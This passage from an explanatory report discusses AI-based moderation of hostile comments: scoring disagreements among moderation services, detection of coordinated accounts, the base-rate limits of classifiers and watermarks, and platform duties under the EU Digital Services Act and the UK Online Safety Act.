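In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven systems, including four large language models and two moderation services, on more than 1.3 million template sentences about 125 groups. Average scores ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for the moderation service of the French company Mistral. This range overstates the practical disagreement, because a platform can set a higher threshold for a system that gives higher scores.

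A threshold can't correct differences in how a system treats different targets. OpenAI's moderation service gave the hateful sentences an average score of 0.814 when they were about Christians and 0.417 when they were about "woke people". Mistral's service gave them 0.970 and 0.943. With a threshold of 0.6, OpenAI's service would tend to flag only the sentences about Christians, while Mistral's would tend to flag both. Neither result is clearly wrong, since most definitions of hate speech cover religion but not political opinion. But a platform that switches services may unintentionally change its policy on political insults.

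The speaker's identity can affect a model's verdict, as can the target's. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) tested four language models and found that some verdicts flipped when the researchers added a marker of the speaker's ethnicity, such as a dialect. Both studies used models that are now old, so newer ones may give different numbers. A platform could repeat either test on its current moderator at little expense, and should do so before letting the model delete anything on its own.

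### Accounts, coordination and labels

Platforms can also look at who is posting. Fifty accounts that registered in the same hour and reply to the same person within seconds are suspicious whatever their comments contain. This approach avoids the problem of unfamiliar wording, and it is how 4chan users noticed Kilcher's bots.

Suppose the 50,000 generated comments in the earlier example came from 1,000 accounts that posted 50 each. If the platform identifies 600 of those accounts and deletes everything they posted, the number of generated comments that escape moderation falls from 25,000 to about 10,000, even without a better text detector. This estimate assumes that the comments the detector misses are spread evenly across the accounts.

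Investigations of this kind require skilled staff and data that outsiders can't see. They can also wrongly flag innocent people. For example, members of a residents' group may all post similar objections to the cycle lane on the evening after a meeting, and many may have opened accounts just to post them. Deleting 600 accounts by mistake would be much worse than deleting 600 comments. No study covered here measures how often platforms delete accounts by mistake.

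To label generated text, a platform must first identify it. Suppose a platform used a classifier that was right 75% of the time on both human and generated comments, about what Pagan and colleagues achieved on their most human-sounding replies. Of the 1,050,000 comments in the example, it would correctly label 37,500 as generated and wrongly label 250,000 human ones. Only 13% of its labels would be correct. Newer classifiers are far more accurate on long texts, but most comments are short.

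If companies embedded marks in the text their models generate, moderators would not have to guess whether a model wrote it. The EU's AI Act, which is separate from its law on platforms, requires companies to mark generated output in a form that software can read. This requirement can do little to stop someone from producing unmarked text with an altered open-weight model at home. A mark is also a poor guide to hostility, because many people use a model to translate a polite comment or correct its grammar. Marks would cast doubt on these people while leaving abuse that people write themselves unmarked.

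### Legal duties of platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act covers "illegal content", meaning anything that breaks EU law or the law of a member state. It does not define hate speech or ban rudeness. Platforms must let people report illegal content, decide on reports promptly and give reasons when they remove a post or reduce its visibility. They must also say whether they used automated means. Except on small platforms, users can complain free of charge about a decision, including a decision to leave a reported post online. These complaints can't be settled by automated means alone. Governments may not require platforms to monitor everything that users post.

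Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce risks to society from their services, including risks from fake accounts and automated manipulation. This part of the law is the most relevant to a flood of mildly hostile comments because it covers more than individual posts. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

The UK's Online Safety Act requires services to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps against it. For priority offences, which include threats, harassment and stirring up racial hatred, they must try to prevent users from encountering the content and limit how long it stays up. They must remove any illegal content quickly once they know about it. Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from some legal material, including bullying and abuse based on characteristics such as race or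 religion. Services must also give users a way to complain. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Neither law treats a hostile comment differently because a model wrote it. The British Act states that content a user generates with an automated tool counts as user content, and that a bot can count as a user. Where an offence depends on intention, the platform must consider the intention of the person who may be assumed to control the bot. The EU law lists labelling realistic generated images, audio and video as one way for the largest platforms to reduce risk, but that provision does not mention text.

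A platform's legal responsibility may differ when its own system writes the text. A Munich court ordered Google to stop spreading false claims about two publishers in its AI-generated search summaries, a case covered on Techdirt's page of *liability* stories. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, not as a list of other people's. The order was a temporary injunction about false statements, so it does not settle who is responsible when a platform's chatbot insults someone.

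Most mildly hostile comments are legal for adults to post, so both laws largely leave them to the platform's own rules. Wrongful removal is a danger. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay—Accountability Must Keep Pace* (York and McSherry, 2026) cites leaked documents on mistakes made by Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content. The EU's rights to reasons and to a human decision on complaints give some protection, but only to people who complain.

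Large fines have not yet had much visible effect on hate speech. When Tonneau and colleagues collected tweets for their study, Germany could already fine platforms up to €50 million for systematically failing to remove illegal content, yet Twitter removed no more hate speech in German than in other languages. The first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for breaking the act's transparency rules.
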